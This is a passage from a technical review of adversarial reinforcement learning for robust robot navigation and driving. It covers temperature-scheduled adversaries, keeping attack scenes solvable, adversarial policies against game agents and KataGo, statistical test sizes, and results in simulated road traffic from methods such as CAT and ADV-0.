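At a temperature of 100, the robot gets plenty of practice with the cut-in. At a temperature of 1, the cart rams it almost every time. Lowering the temperature gradually gives the robot time to learn, but the adversary can still choose attacks that the robot can't avoid.

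Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, built a training method on this idea, called QARL (quantal adversarial reinforcement learning). A bonus for randomness, multiplied by the temperature, keeps the adversary's choices varied. After each round, the program lowers the temperature as far as two conditions allow:

1. The protagonist's expected return must stay at or above a fixed threshold.
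2. The new temperatures must not differ too much from the old ones.

If the return drops below the threshold, the temperature stays the same or rises again. The threshold can be low, so the protagonist doesn't have to master one adversary before it faces a stronger one. For a one-legged hopping robot, Reddi and colleagues set the threshold at 5 and considered any policy with a lower return catastrophically poor.

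QARL was tested on 15 simulated control tasks and compared with two methods that raised the adversary's maximum force instead. The force curriculum used the same kind of automatic rule as QARL, while curriculum adversarial training raised the force steadily between 20% and 80% of the way through training. The table shows the change in performance and robustness relative to a standard learning algorithm with no adversary. Performance is the return against a fresh attacker, and robustness is the return when properties such as mass and friction are altered.

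| Method | Performance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| RARL, full strength throughout | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| Force curriculum | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| Curriculum adversarial training | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

Raising the force gradually gave worse performance than using full force throughout, so a gradual increase does not help by itself. QARL may have done better because its adversary could use full force from the first episode but aimed it poorly. The protagonist then meets large, varied disturbances early, much as it would under domain randomisation, whereas an adversary with a low force limit produces only small ones. Reddi and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they deliberately chose strong forces for these tasks, which may favour QARL.

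Another test involved a four-legged robot that had to reach a goal while an adversary blew wind across part of its path. The robot trained with RARL settled on a poor policy. The one trained with QARL learned to anchor itself with one leg while the others moved it forward, and it withstood up to four times the wind force used in training. The robot trained with the force curriculum sometimes managed this too.

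*Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance with Bounded Rationality Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Alvarez, Reddi and D'Eramo, 2025) applies the method to collision avoidance. Its version, Hi-QARL, trains a simulated Unitree GO1, a four-legged robot, to cross a room that contains a moving obstacle. One network controls the legs and another chooses the robot's speed and direction. The adversary controls only how fast the obstacle slides from side to side. Its reward is e^−d, where d is the sideways distance between robot and obstacle, with no bonus for a collision. The adversary therefore earns 1 when the obstacle is directly in the robot's path and about 0.37 when it is one unit to the side.

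The obstacle moves almost at random at first and blocks more deliberately as the temperature falls. As in QARL, the temperature can fall only while the robot's return stays above a threshold.

The final test put the robot in a new layout with a highly rational moving obstacle and two fixed obstacles in random places. Holgado-Alvarez and colleagues compared four ways of training over ten runs each:

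| Obstacle in training | Score in the final test |
|---|---|
| Fixed, in a random place | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Moving at random | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Adversary without the schedule (RARL) | 0.13 ± 0.01 |
| Adversary with the schedule (Hi-QARL) | 0.39 ± 0.09 |

The reported scores are probably fractions, meaning 39% and 13%, although each is printed with a per cent sign. Read literally, the best robot's score would mean about four successes in 1,000 attempts, which hardly fits the paper's description of a reliable improvement. The success curves also put Hi-QARL ahead of RARL, but they do not settle how to read the scores, because they track each robot during training against its own adversary, without the two extra obstacles. Their values therefore need not match those of the final test.

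On either reading, Hi-QARL scores three times as high as RARL but still fails most of the time. Holgado-Alvarez and colleagues acknowledge that their robot can handle only one obstacle in front of it at a time. They do not say which training run supplied the moving obstacle for the test. If it came from Hi-QARL's own training, the comparison has the same weakness as the one by Ye and colleagues.

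### Keeping the difficult scenes solvable

Mei and colleagues tackle unavoidable attacks directly in their road-driving method, AlignADV. To teach their generator of dangerous traffic which paths leave a way out, they use a rule-based expert driver:

1. The generator proposes 32 paths for a vehicle in a recorded traffic scene.
2. The expert drives the protagonist's car against each path in simulation.
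3. A path counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and covers at least 85% of its route.
4. The program pairs solvable paths with unsolvable ones from the same scene, and adjusts the generator to make the solvable path in each pair more likely.

The adjustment uses direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. If the expert fails on all 32 paths, those on which it got further count as the better outputs. The adjustment leaves out scenes in which all 32 paths are solvable.

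The number of unsolvable cases fell from 606 to 20, raising the solvable share from 96.05% to 99.87%. These percentages match 32 paths for each of the study's 480 scenes, so the count apparently includes scenes used to adjust the generator. The remaining cases were still dangerous. The average minimum time to collision (how long two vehicles would take to collide if they kept their current motion) fell only from 0.582 to 0.577 seconds. The paths stayed about as varied.

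The unsolvable paths that were removed made up only 4% of the cases, but they were probably a larger share of the scenes the car actually met, because the training program picks the candidate most likely to cause a collision.

AlignADV also chooses which scenes to practise. A second network predicts the car's chance of success in each scene from its current behaviour, without a full simulation, and the program samples scenes in proportion to the predicted chance of failure. It updates the predictions every 25,000 steps during a training run of 1 million steps. The share of episodes that use new adversarial scenes rises from zero to 90% by the halfway point.

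The weight 1 − p is highest for scenes the protagonist never survives, whereas the learnability score of Rutherford and colleagues, p × (1 − p), is zero for them. If the generator still produced many impossible scenes, this weighting would fill training with them, so the sampling rule depends on the solvability step.

Mei and colleagues trained on 382 scenes and tested on the other 98. The table gives crash and route completion rates in normal traffic and in adversarial scenes. The last column shows the reduction in training steps needed to bring the crash rate in normal traffic below 16%, compared with unrestricted adversarial training.

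| Training scenes and sampling | Normal: crashes | Normal: completion | Adversarial: crashes | Adversarial: completion | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.65% | 73.69% | 40.31% | 65.77% | never below 16% |
| Unrestricted adversary, random sampling | 15.95% | 75.73% | 35.77% | 67.68% | baseline |
| Solvable adversary, random sampling | 14.79% | 77.84% | 33.27% | 70.10% | 27.1% |
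| Solvable adversary, sampling by past results | 14.85% | 77.13% | 34.97% | 69.22% | 3.9% |
| Solvable adversary, sampling by predicted failure | 11.80% | 79.30% | 31.37% | 71.66% | 40.6% |

Solvability alone lowered the crash rate in normal traffic by 1.2 percentage points, less than the spread between training runs (1.3 points for the unrestricted adversary and 2.6 for the solvable one). Sampling by predicted failure lowered it by another 3 points. Completion rates also improved, so the cars did not avoid crashes merely by stopping.

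The 40.6% saving is the most favourable of several figures. Unrestricted training needed 950,002 steps to get below 16% and finished at 15.95%, so a slightly different threshold could have changed the saving considerably. The saving was 32.1% for the completion target in normal traffic and 30.9% for the crash target in adversarial scenes. These figures also appear to leave out the preparation, which included running the expert on thousands of paths and training the prediction network.

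The definition of "solvable" depends on what this expert can do. The expert follows its lane and has two emergency responses. It brakes for a threat from the front or side, and accelerates away from a threat behind if the road ahead is clear. It doesn't change lanes to escape.

Suppose a car travelling at 25 metres per second meets an obstacle 30 metres ahead. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 39 metres to stop. If it can accelerate sideways at 5 metres per second squared, it can move 2 metres to the side while travelling about 22 metres forward. A good driver with a free lane could therefore avoid the crash. The expert would hit the obstacle, and the program would label the scene unsolvable. The generator then learns to produce fewer such scenes, and the protagonist gets less practice in swerving.

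The definition can also be too generous. The expert knows where every other vehicle will be over the next few seconds, so it can brake for a car that is still hidden behind a lorry. The protagonist doesn't have this information and may have no way to survive the same scene.

Mei and colleagues suggest replacing the expert with a group of more advanced ones. That would recover scenes in which swerving works, but the labels would still be too generous if the new experts also knew the future. An expert limited to the protagonist's observations would avoid this problem, but it would presumably fail more often and so discard more scenes.

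### Judging force by its effect

*Taming the Adversary* uses a method called CoDRA (cost-to-disturbance ratio adversarial training) to stop the adversary from winning simply by pushing harder. The adversary tries to maximise

total cost to the protagonist / total squared size of the disturbance.

Doubling the force quadruples the denominator, so it benefits the adversary only if the cost more than quadruples. Suppose a force of 1 causes a cost of 10. If a force of 2 raises the cost to 30, the ratio falls from 10 to 7.5, so the adversary does better with the smaller push. If the larger push tips the robot over and raises the cost to 60, the ratio rises to 15. The adversary therefore saves its large pushes for moments when they do disproportionate damage. The protagonist's updates still point towards lower cost, and only their size changes.

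By itself, the ratio could also reward an adversary for doing almost nothing, because even an undisturbed robot has some cost, and dividing that cost by a tiny force gives a huge number. CoDRA weakens this incentive near zero force by adding 1 to its estimates of both the cost and the force when it scales the updates.

CoDRA's tests trained each method 20 times on carts that balance poles. With two linked poles, CoDRA had the lowest cost at every constant sideways force tested. At a force of 4, its controller let the poles fall in 8% of episodes, compared with 54% to 100% for the five main alternatives. At a force of 6, beyond the adversary's training limit of 5, the poles fell in 78% of episodes with CoDRA and 87% to 100% with the alternatives. With a single pole, CoDRA's cost without disturbance was 1.91, compared with 0.59 for RARL, and it ranked third of six under the strongest force.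 The method seems to help most when an unrestrained adversary would quickly make the system fall.

Neither task involved navigation. Zero force means no disturbance, but a cart driving across a room has no obvious equivalent, because even ordinary driving affects the robot. To use the ratio for collisions, a designer would need another measure of disturbance, such as how far the cart departs from its usual path.

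*LiRA* instead limits how much the disturbance may worsen the robot's predictions. It trains a model to predict what will happen next, once with knowledge of the disturbance and once without. If the difference in accuracy exceeds a set tolerance, the adversary falls back towards mild background noise; otherwise it may grow stronger. On a physical four-legged robot, *LiRA* made this adjustment separately for each state, so a robot close to losing its balance could face weaker disturbances than a stable one.

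That robot learned without simulation, from about 80 minutes of recorded movement that took just under two hours to collect. The adversary applied virtual forces through the robot's controller. The forces stayed close to background level for the first half of training and then grew. Halfway through, the robot tried to stand still under a virtual force of about 150 newtons, roughly its own weight, and lost its balance. By the end, it walked in the direction of the push.

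### Signs of a mismatch in the training curves

The protagonist's return depends on the adversary's strength as well as the protagonist's skill, so it can be misleading by itself. In the example at the start of this section, a robot that always swerves gets 15 against the slow cart and 9 against the medium one. Its return therefore falls when the schedule moves from the slow cart to the medium one, even though it drives as well as before. Designers should plot the adversary's strength beside the return and regularly test the protagonist at one fixed strength.

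| What to plot | Adversary too strong | Adversary too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Protagonist's return | Low and nearly the same in every episode | High early on, with no dip when strength rises |
| Episode length | Short, or longer without more arrivals | About the same as with no adversary |
| Effect of the adversary | Wins whatever the protagonist does | Does no more damage than random moves |
| Automatic schedule | Strength stalls or falls back | Strength still far from its target at the end |

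A drop in return after the adversary gets stronger is normal if the protagonist recovers, as Ye and colleagues' robot did after both jumps. If it doesn't recover, the increase was too large. High returns are as ambiguous as a count of zero collisions, so a designer should also test the frozen protagonist at the next strength level or against a fresh attacker.

Reddi and colleagues found that an automatic schedule produced more robust policies when it allowed medium-sized changes in temperature than when it allowed only very small changes or large ones. With very small changes, the adversary was still far from rational at the end of training. With large changes, its behaviour shifted too abruptly for the protagonist to adapt, so the protagonist's return fell and the schedule stopped advancing.

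Automatic control can also fail late in training. When *LiRA*'s training continued from 160 to 240 episodes, the disturbances grew more aggressive and the robot fell off balance more often. The program should have weakened the adversary again, but it reacted too slowly to correct the mismatch before the run ended. The paper suggests that the worst cases were too small a share of the stored data to influence the adjustment. A designer who saves policies throughout training can return to one from before such a decline.

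## Testing whether the protagonist has become more robust

Training curves can't show how robust the finished protagonist is. To find out, a tester freezes the protagonist and runs these tests in order:

| Test | A good result shows that the protagonist | It leaves open whether |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ordinary conditions, no adversary | has not become slow or timid | it can handle any danger |
| 2. The training adversary | learned to counter that opponent | it only memorised the opponent's habits |
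| 3. Held-out adversaries | copes with opponents it never met | it would survive an attack on its own weak points |
| 4. Fresh attackers | has no weakness that this attack method found with this much training | a longer or different search would succeed |
| 5. Changed physics or sensors | tolerates errors in the simulator | it can avoid other traffic |
| 6. Naturally occurring dangerous cases | can handle hazards that no adversary designed | it can handle hazards too rare to appear in the collection |

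Testing the protagonist against its training adversary, then held-out adversaries, then a newly trained attacker helps to locate the fault. If it beats its training adversary but loses to held-out ones, it has overfitted to that adversary, as Vinitsky and colleagues found when they swapped adversaries between protagonists. If it loses only to the new attacker, it has a weakness that the earlier opponents did not exploit.

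Held-out adversaries should come from separate training runs, and preferably from methods with different rewards. The evaluation of ADV-0 includes cross-tests of this kind. New adversaries should at first obey the same limits as the training adversary, so that collisions stay avoidable. Tests should also vary physics and sensors beyond the range used in training.

Recordings of near misses can supply natural dangerous cases, although the recorded vehicles don't react to the protagonist. Testing on these cases doesn't replace the test in ordinary conditions. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that over 90% of autonomous vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand.

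### Giving the baseline the same chances

Every test needs a baseline policy trained without the adversary. If the baseline trained for less time than the protagonist, the comparison mixes the effect of the adversary with the effect of extra training.

A difference in total training is easy to overlook. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, Ahmed (2026) gave the baseline as many simulation steps as the policies trained under attack. But those policies started as copies of the finished baseline, so they had twice as many steps in total. A fairer baseline would have continued ordinary training for the same number of extra steps.

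Uneven tuning can also bias the comparison. Suppose a designer tries 20 settings for the new method and one for the baseline. If all the settings are equally good and success rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the best of the 20 runs will score about 5.6 points above average by luck alone.

### Attackers that win by falling over

A policy can beat a range of competent opponents and still lose to a very strange one. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2019) demonstrated this in games between simulated robots. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to get past a humanoid blocker to a finish line. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout, and in the two Sumo games, a pair of humanoids or four-legged "ants" try to knock each other over.

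The victims were existing policies trained by self-play, against randomly chosen past versions of their opponents, for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze each victim and trained an attacker against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's own training. This took about eight hours on four processor cores. The attacker couldn't inspect the victim's network or alter its sensor readings. It received a positive reward for winning and a negative one for losing or drawing. The researchers trained five attackers per victim and kept the best.

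In the game You Shall Not Pass, the best attacker dropped to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without any contact. The attacker won 86% of 1,000 games, while a normal blocker won 47%. Blockers that moved at random or didn't move at all won less than 1%, even though the attacker's movements also looked random.

To find out why this worked, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker from the runner by replacing its position with a fixed, typical starting position:

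| Runner | Normal blocker wins | Attacker wins |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Doesn't see the blocker | 78% | about 1% |

When the runner could not see its opponent, it did worse against a normal blocker but became almost unbeatable against the attacker. The attacker had therefore won by showing the runner body positions that its network handled badly, not by obstructing it. The network's internal activity was also very different against the attacker than in normal games, which supports this explanation.

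The attack's success varied by victim and by body type. In the humanoid Sumo game, a player that falls over loses at once, so the attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the attacker won 62% and 45% of games, fewer than normal opponents did. Attackers also did much worse in the ant version. Gleave and colleagues suspect that this is because the victim sees an ant's joint positions as only 15 numbers, compared with 24 for a humanoid, so the attacker has fewer inputs through which to mislead it.

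### Fixing one weakness and finding another

The obvious remedy is to train the victim against the attacker that beat it. When Gleave and colleagues did this with the runner, the attacker's win rate dropped from 87% to about 10%, but the runner could no longer play well against a normal blocker. A second version, trained against the attacker in some episodes and a normal blocker in others, kept more of its skill, though the normal blocker still won 57% of games against it, up from 48% against the original runner.

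The researchers then trained new attackers against both retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the first attacker had. Testing only against the first attacker would have suggested a large gain in robustness, even though a few more hours of attacker training were enough to beat the runners again.

Retraining did have some benefit, since the new attackers could no longer win just by confusing the runner and had to trip it by lying on the ground. Gleave and colleagues suggest that training against a growing pool of attackers might protect against a wider range of them.

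### Training towards an equilibrium

In *PATROL*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue that retraining against one attacker after another may not converge even in simple games, as the corridor game also shows. Their method instead searches for an equilibrium by training two policies for each player and updating each policy against the strongest opponent available.

Guo and colleagues tested PATROL in the four games above, plus a table-tennis game and the strategy game StarCraft II. They trained fresh attackers, using the same attack settings, against PATROL's policies and against policies from three versions of self-play. All the methods used the same network design, learning rate and number of training iterations, but PATROL used more computing because it trained more policies.

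The fresh attackers won less often against PATROL's policies in most of the games, with no clear difference in ant Sumo. They also never did better on average than the opponent that had trained alongside the PATROL policy, as one would expect near an equilibrium.

Guo and colleagues prove that PATROL approaches an equilibrium under certain assumptions, including a smooth value function and enough training episodes. At an equilibrium, no opponent can push a player below the value of the game, but that value may be low. In You Shall Not Pass, one side's PATROL policy won only 24% of games against the other side's, so the guarantee for that side would be a win rate of about 24%.

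The proof also covers only two players with exactly opposed rewards. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that PATROL worked against its attack in that setting, provided the defender already knew about the attacking agent. PATROL's robustness collapsed when the number of adversaries changed and the attackers retrained.

### Hardening Go programs

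The humanoid policies were not very skilled, so their weaknesses might have come from a general lack of ability. Go programs are a harder test because they play far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes attackers that won over 97% of games against KataGo, the strongest publicly available program. The attackers were trained with less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and they lose to human amateurs. Their main strategy is the cyclic attack, in which KataGo fails to notice that a ring-shaped group of its stones is in danger.

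Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences for the Go program KataGo. The first added practice games that started from cyclic positions. The second alternated between training an attacker and retraining KataGo for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old design caused the vulnerability.

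| Defence | Games lost to the original attack | Games lost to a newly trained attack |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from cyclic positions | 0% | 92% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | a few per cent at most | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% |

The amount of search before each move varied between these tests, so the rows are not directly comparable. In every row, though, replaying the original attack made the agent look far more robust than it was. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the cyclic attack, which people can easily learn to defend against.

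The nine-round defence made KataGo harder to attack. The attacker that won 81% of games when KataGo could examine 512 positions per move won only 4% when KataGo could examine 4,096, even after much more training. A tester who tried only this attacker at the higher setting would have declared the defence a success. But the attacker from the ninth round still won 42% of games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Three earlier attackers in the series had got stuck during training, which made the versions of KataGo they faced look more robust than they were.

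A collision-avoidance test should therefore use several fresh attackers with different starting points. If each has a 30% chance of finding an existing weakness, five attackers will all miss it 17% of the time, and ten will 3% of the time. The tester should also report how much training the attackers needed, which Tseng and colleagues treat as one measure of robustness. The number of episodes before the first collision in ARC is a similar measure.

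### From competitive games to collision avoidance

Gleave and colleagues chose zero-sum games partly because, in a cooperative task like driving, even the best possible driver may be exploitable. In their experiments, the runner that lost to a blocker lying on the ground was clearly at fault, since a runner that could not see the blocker won easily. A car facing a determined attacker may be unable to avoid a crash, so the tester must also check that the crashes were avoidable.

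A driving adversary may also have fewer ways to confuse its victim. It can't twist its body into strange positions, and in ARC it controlled only the acceleration of one car. Training with 25 adversaries in ARC prevented most collisions with new attackers, which is better than any of the Go defences did. This fits the difference between humanoids and ants, but ARC covered only one simple driving task. A policy that steers from camera images has far more inputs, so it may be easier to confuse.

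The warning about old attackers also applies to navigation agents, as ARC's results with a single training adversary show. The blindness test, which hides the adversary from the robot, should be useful too. This should cause more collisions, because the robot can no longer dodge the adversary. If there are fewer collisions, the adversary has been causing them by confusing the robot.

### How many episodes a claim needs

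A policy with a true crash rate of p completes n independent episodes without a crash with probability (1 − p)^n. For 500 episodes, this probability falls to 5% when p is about 0.6%. A tester who sees no crashes in 500 episodes can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.6%, or one crash in 170 episodes. The best policy of Ma and colleagues never left the road in 500 test episodes, which supports no stronger claim than this.

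After n episodes without a crash, the 95% upper confidence limit on the crash rate is about 3/n. To claim a crash rate below 0.1%, a tester therefore needs about 3,000 episodes with no crashes, or about 4,700 with one. If the episodes include an adversary, the limit applies only to that adversary.

Comparing two policies can take just as many episodes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between crash rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each policy needs about

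n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

episodes. For rates of 24% and 28%, this gives 7.85 × 0.384 / 0.0016, or about 1,900 episodes per policy. With 100 episodes each, the measured difference has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

Gupta and colleagues ran 100 trials per condition, so the difference in how often their adversary hit the protagonists, 22% versus 34%, could just about be due to chance. The improvement in moving traffic, from 23% to 61%, is far too large to be due to chance.

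A tester can often use fewer episodes by running both policies from the same starting situations, as Ahmed did. This helps less when an adversary reacts to the protagonist, because the episodes soon diverge.

More episodes can't make up for too few training runs. Testing two policies 1,900 times each shows which policy is better, but retraining both with the same methods might produce a different ranking. When Ahmed repeated the last stage of training three times, the success rates under the most damaging attack were 72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2%.

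### From crashes under attack to crashes on the road

An adversary creates dangerous situations far more often than ordinary traffic does, so the crash rate under attack is a poor estimate of the crash rate on the road. It may even rank two policies in the wrong order, because a policy that crashes less often under attack can still be more dangerous on the road if its crashes happen in common situations and the other policy's happen in rare ones.

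Measuring the natural rate directly takes a lot of driving. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports that the average US driver crashes about 1.9 times per million miles. By the 3/n rule, a car would need about 1.6 million crash-free miles to show that it is at least that safe.

Reweighting, which statisticians call *importance sampling*, can link the two rates. The tester lets the adversary create danger often, then counts each crash according to how likely the same events were in natural traffic:

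estimated crash rate = average over all test episodes of (1 for a crash, 0 otherwise) × P/Q

where P is the probability of the other vehicles' moves in natural traffic and Q is their probability in the test.

The robot that always drives the shortest line past the cabinet crashes whenever the cart shoots out, which happens in one natural episode in 1,000 but in half the test episodes. Each test crash therefore counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a crash, and the estimated crash rate is 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.1%, the robot's true rate. Estimating that rate to within 30% at 95% confidence takes about 43 test episodes, compared with about 43,000 natural ones.

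Three requirements limit where this works:

- The test must be able to produce every situation that could lead to a natural crash. If the adversary only ever attacks from the left, no weighting can recover the crashes that come from the right.
- The tester must know the natural probability of each move. Recorded traffic can supply this for lane changes and braking, but there is no obvious equivalent for an adversary that pushes on a robot's foot.
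- The adversary must intervene sparingly. The weights of successive moves multiply, so five moves that are each 100 times as likely as in nature give a weight of one in 10 billion. The estimate then depends on a few episodes with unusually large weights.

Feng and colleagues met the last requirement by letting the surrounding vehicles drive naturally most of the time. At critical moments, a neural network set the probability that the most threatening vehicle would make a dangerous move. They rewarded the network for making the final estimate more precise, not for causing as many crashes as possible.

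When attacked on a simulated two-lane highway, the car under test crashed in about one in 310 drives of 400 metres. In natural simulated traffic, it crashed in one in 6.3 million. The raw rate under attack was about 20,000 times too high, but after reweighting it agreed with the natural rate. Reaching the chosen precision took an average of 91,000 test drives with attacks, compared with 190 million in natural traffic. Feng and colleagues also drove a real car among simulated vehicles on two test tracks, and needed only 156 test drives on one and 117 on the other.

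The estimate can also be badly wrong without any obvious sign. Designers often decide which moves are dangerous by using a stand-in, a simple model of how the car under test might drive. One test in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) used a stand-in that drove more cautiously than the car. The test rarely produced situations that were dangerous only for the less cautious car, so the estimate never reached the true crash rate. Combining three stand-ins with different driving styles fixed this for all three cars tested.

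Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) have since used the method to estimate a crash rate for a complete driving system, the open-source Autoware.Universe. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* gives an estimate of about three crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. An earlier version, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), reports about 3,500 test episodes, which took 936 hours to run. Autoware.Universe also passed only 6 of 14 tests of specific skills, in which the testers set up known situations such as another car cutting in. Separate skill tests like these are a useful check because a reweighted crash rate is only as accurate as the model of natural traffic behind it.

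### Choosing the final model by its score under attack

Training produces many saved versions of the protagonist, and the last one is not necessarily the best. Designers often keep the one with the highest ordinary return, but this can discard the robustness that adversarial training was meant to produce.

Ahmed chose which version of the agents to keep from training by how well they performed under attack. The task was to guide four agents across an 8 × 8 grid to separate goals while an attacker falsified what each agent saw. At regular intervals during training, the program measured the share of agents that reached their goals under two kinds of attack, each at two strengths, and kept the version with the highest average. Choosing by success in ordinary conditions usually picked an early, somewhat fragile version. The later version chosen under attack did slightly worse in ordinary conditions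 but much better in the worst case.

The final policies came from one of two training methods:

| Policy | Success without attack | Success under the most damaging of 21 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 95.8% | 2.5% |
| Trained under attack | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Same, with extra training for stable choices | 95.0% | 77.5% |

Ahmed changed both the training and the selection, so the table doesn't show how much the selection contributed. The apparent gain without attack, from 95.8% to 96.7%, is one more agent out of 120 reaching its goal.

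The score also depends heavily on which attacks it includes. The baseline's 2.5% came from a single-step attack. A ten-step search, which ought to find more damaging changes of the same size, left the baseline with 72.5% success even in the worst of five attempts. Against that search, the best policy led by only 10 percentage points. An average can hide such differences, because a policy that scores 95% under three attacks and 40% under the fourth has a higher average than one that scores 80% under all four.

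Whichever score a designer uses, the chosen model's score will overstate how good it is, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. Ahmed therefore used separate sets of random maps for training, selection and the final results. For collision avoidance, a designer could select the model using saved adversaries from other training runs and train the fresh attackers only after making the choice, so that they remain an independent test.

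## Results in simulated road traffic

Studies of road driving increasingly train and test on recorded traffic. Researchers load a few seconds of a real street scene into a simulator and put the protagonist in control of one car. The other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, except for one or more that follow an adversarial path. This provides hundreds of realistic scenes that nobody has to design by hand.

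Replayed vehicles cannot react, so even without an adversary, crash rates from these scenes probably include some rear-end collisions that an attentive driver behind would have prevented.

### CAT, the usual baseline

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, introduced the method that most later work uses for comparison. CAT stands for closed-loop adversarial training. They imported 500 scenes with complex interactions from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic, into the open-source simulator MetaDrive. The dataset marks one vehicle in each scene as relevant to the protagonist's car, and CAT makes that vehicle the attacker. Each training episode has four steps:

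1. A motion-prediction model, trained on ordinary traffic, proposes several paths for the attacker and gives each a probability.
2. The program retrieves the protagonist's latest drives through the same scene and checks which of them each path would hit.
3. It multiplies the path's probability by the share of drives that the path would hit. Later collisions count for less, because predictions become less certain with time.
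4. The attacker follows the path with the highest score. The protagonist drives through the scene, learns from the result and adds the drive to its record.

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 30% to a gentle lane change and 5% to a sharp cut-in. The lane change would cause a collision in one of the protagonist's last five drives, and the cut-in would cause one in all five. If the drives count equally and timing is ignored, the lane change scores 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and the cut-in scores 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, so the attacker chooses the lane change. Once the protagonist has learned to avoid that collision, the lane change's score drops to 0 and the attacker switches to the cut-in.

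Choosing among ready-made paths is also fast. An earlier method, STRIVE, needed minutes to optimise the traffic in one scene, which is too slow for training over millions of episodes. Zhang and colleagues report that CAT made driving safer in both the recorded and the adversarial versions of scenes held out from training.

CAT has two limitations. Its score counts only collisions, not other failures. Also, although the choice of path adapts to the protagonist, the prediction model never changes, so it may rarely generate the unusual manoeuvres that could still cause a collision once the protagonist has improved a lot.

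### How ADV-0 builds its attacks

ADV-0, the method in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, changes both. It uses the same simulator and dataset, with scenes of nine seconds. The protagonist earns reward for progress and speed, plus 10 for reaching its destination, and loses 10 for a collision or for leaving the road. Training alternates between the two sides:

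1. A pretrained generator proposes 32 paths for the attacking vehicle.
2. A quick geometric calculation estimates the protagonist's return against each path, using its last five drives through that scene.
3. The program draws one path at random, strongly favouring those with low estimated returns, and the protagonist trains against it.
4. At intervals, the program freezes the protagonist and sorts newly proposed paths into pairs. It adjusts the generator to make the more damaging path in each pair more likely, and skips pairs with similar returns or nearly identical routes.

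The adjustment in step 4 also penalizes the generator for drifting from a frozen copy of itself, which represents ordinary traffic. Mei and colleagues adjusted the generator in AlignADV with the same kind of ranked pairs, but ranked the paths by whether an expert could survive them. ADV-0 does not check whether an expert could survive, so it relies on plausibility to keep attacks fair.

In theory, the ideal attacker chooses each path with a probability proportional to

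(probability of the path in ordinary traffic) × exp(−protagonist's return / τ).

The temperature τ determines how the adversary trades off plausibility against damage. If one path is ten times rarer than another, it must lower the return by 2.3τ more for the adversary to choose both equally often.

Scoring attacks by the whole return widens the range of failures. When the program chose attacks only for their collisions, the protagonist crashed in 57% of test drives and failed in some other way in 8%. When it chose them by estimated return, the figures were 51% and 21%. The other failures included stalling at junctions and straying from the route.

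The geometric estimate is imperfect because it uses old drives, and the protagonist may react differently to a new attack. In a check with 12,800 simulated drives, the estimate ranked two paths correctly 80% of the time when their true returns differed by more than 5. It picked the most damaging of the 32 paths 61% of the time.

### The cross-test

The main experiment used 400 scenes for training and 100 others for testing. It compared five ways of training, each with six learning algorithms and five random seeds per algorithm. Every trained car then drove in ordinary replayed traffic and against four attackers, including SAGE, which none of the cars had trained against. The heuristic adversary follows fixed rules. The table shows crash rates.

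| Training | Ordinary replay | ADV-0 | CAT | SAGE | Heuristic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 28.9% | 27.1% | 26.3% | 21.7% | 24.0% |
| ADV-0, generator never updated | 16.7% | 31.7% | 29.9% | 27.0% | 23.9% | 25.8% |
| CAT | 18.3% | 33.2% | 31.3% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 27.9% |
| Heuristic adversary | 20.1% | 33.1% | 31.1% | 31.2% | 27.9% | 28.7% |
| Replay only | 20.9% | 37.4% | 36.8% | 33.9% | 31.0% | 32.0% |

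ADV-0 had the lowest crash rate in every column. Its average was 2.6 to 5.5 percentage points lower than CAT's across all six learning algorithms. Cars trained with ADV-0 also covered an average of 71.0% of their routes, compared with 64.4% after replay training, so they did not avoid crashes simply by stopping.

About half of the lead over CAT came from choosing attacks by their effect on the return. That alone lowered the average from 27.9% to 25.8%, and updating the generator lowered it by another 1.8 points. The updates have to continue, though. In a separate comparison using only the TD3 learning algorithm, a generator that learned only from attacks on the untrained car produced a crash rate of 37.8%, compared with 34.4% for replay training and 25.5% for continual updating. ARC's follower also became more vulnerable after training against one fixed adversary.

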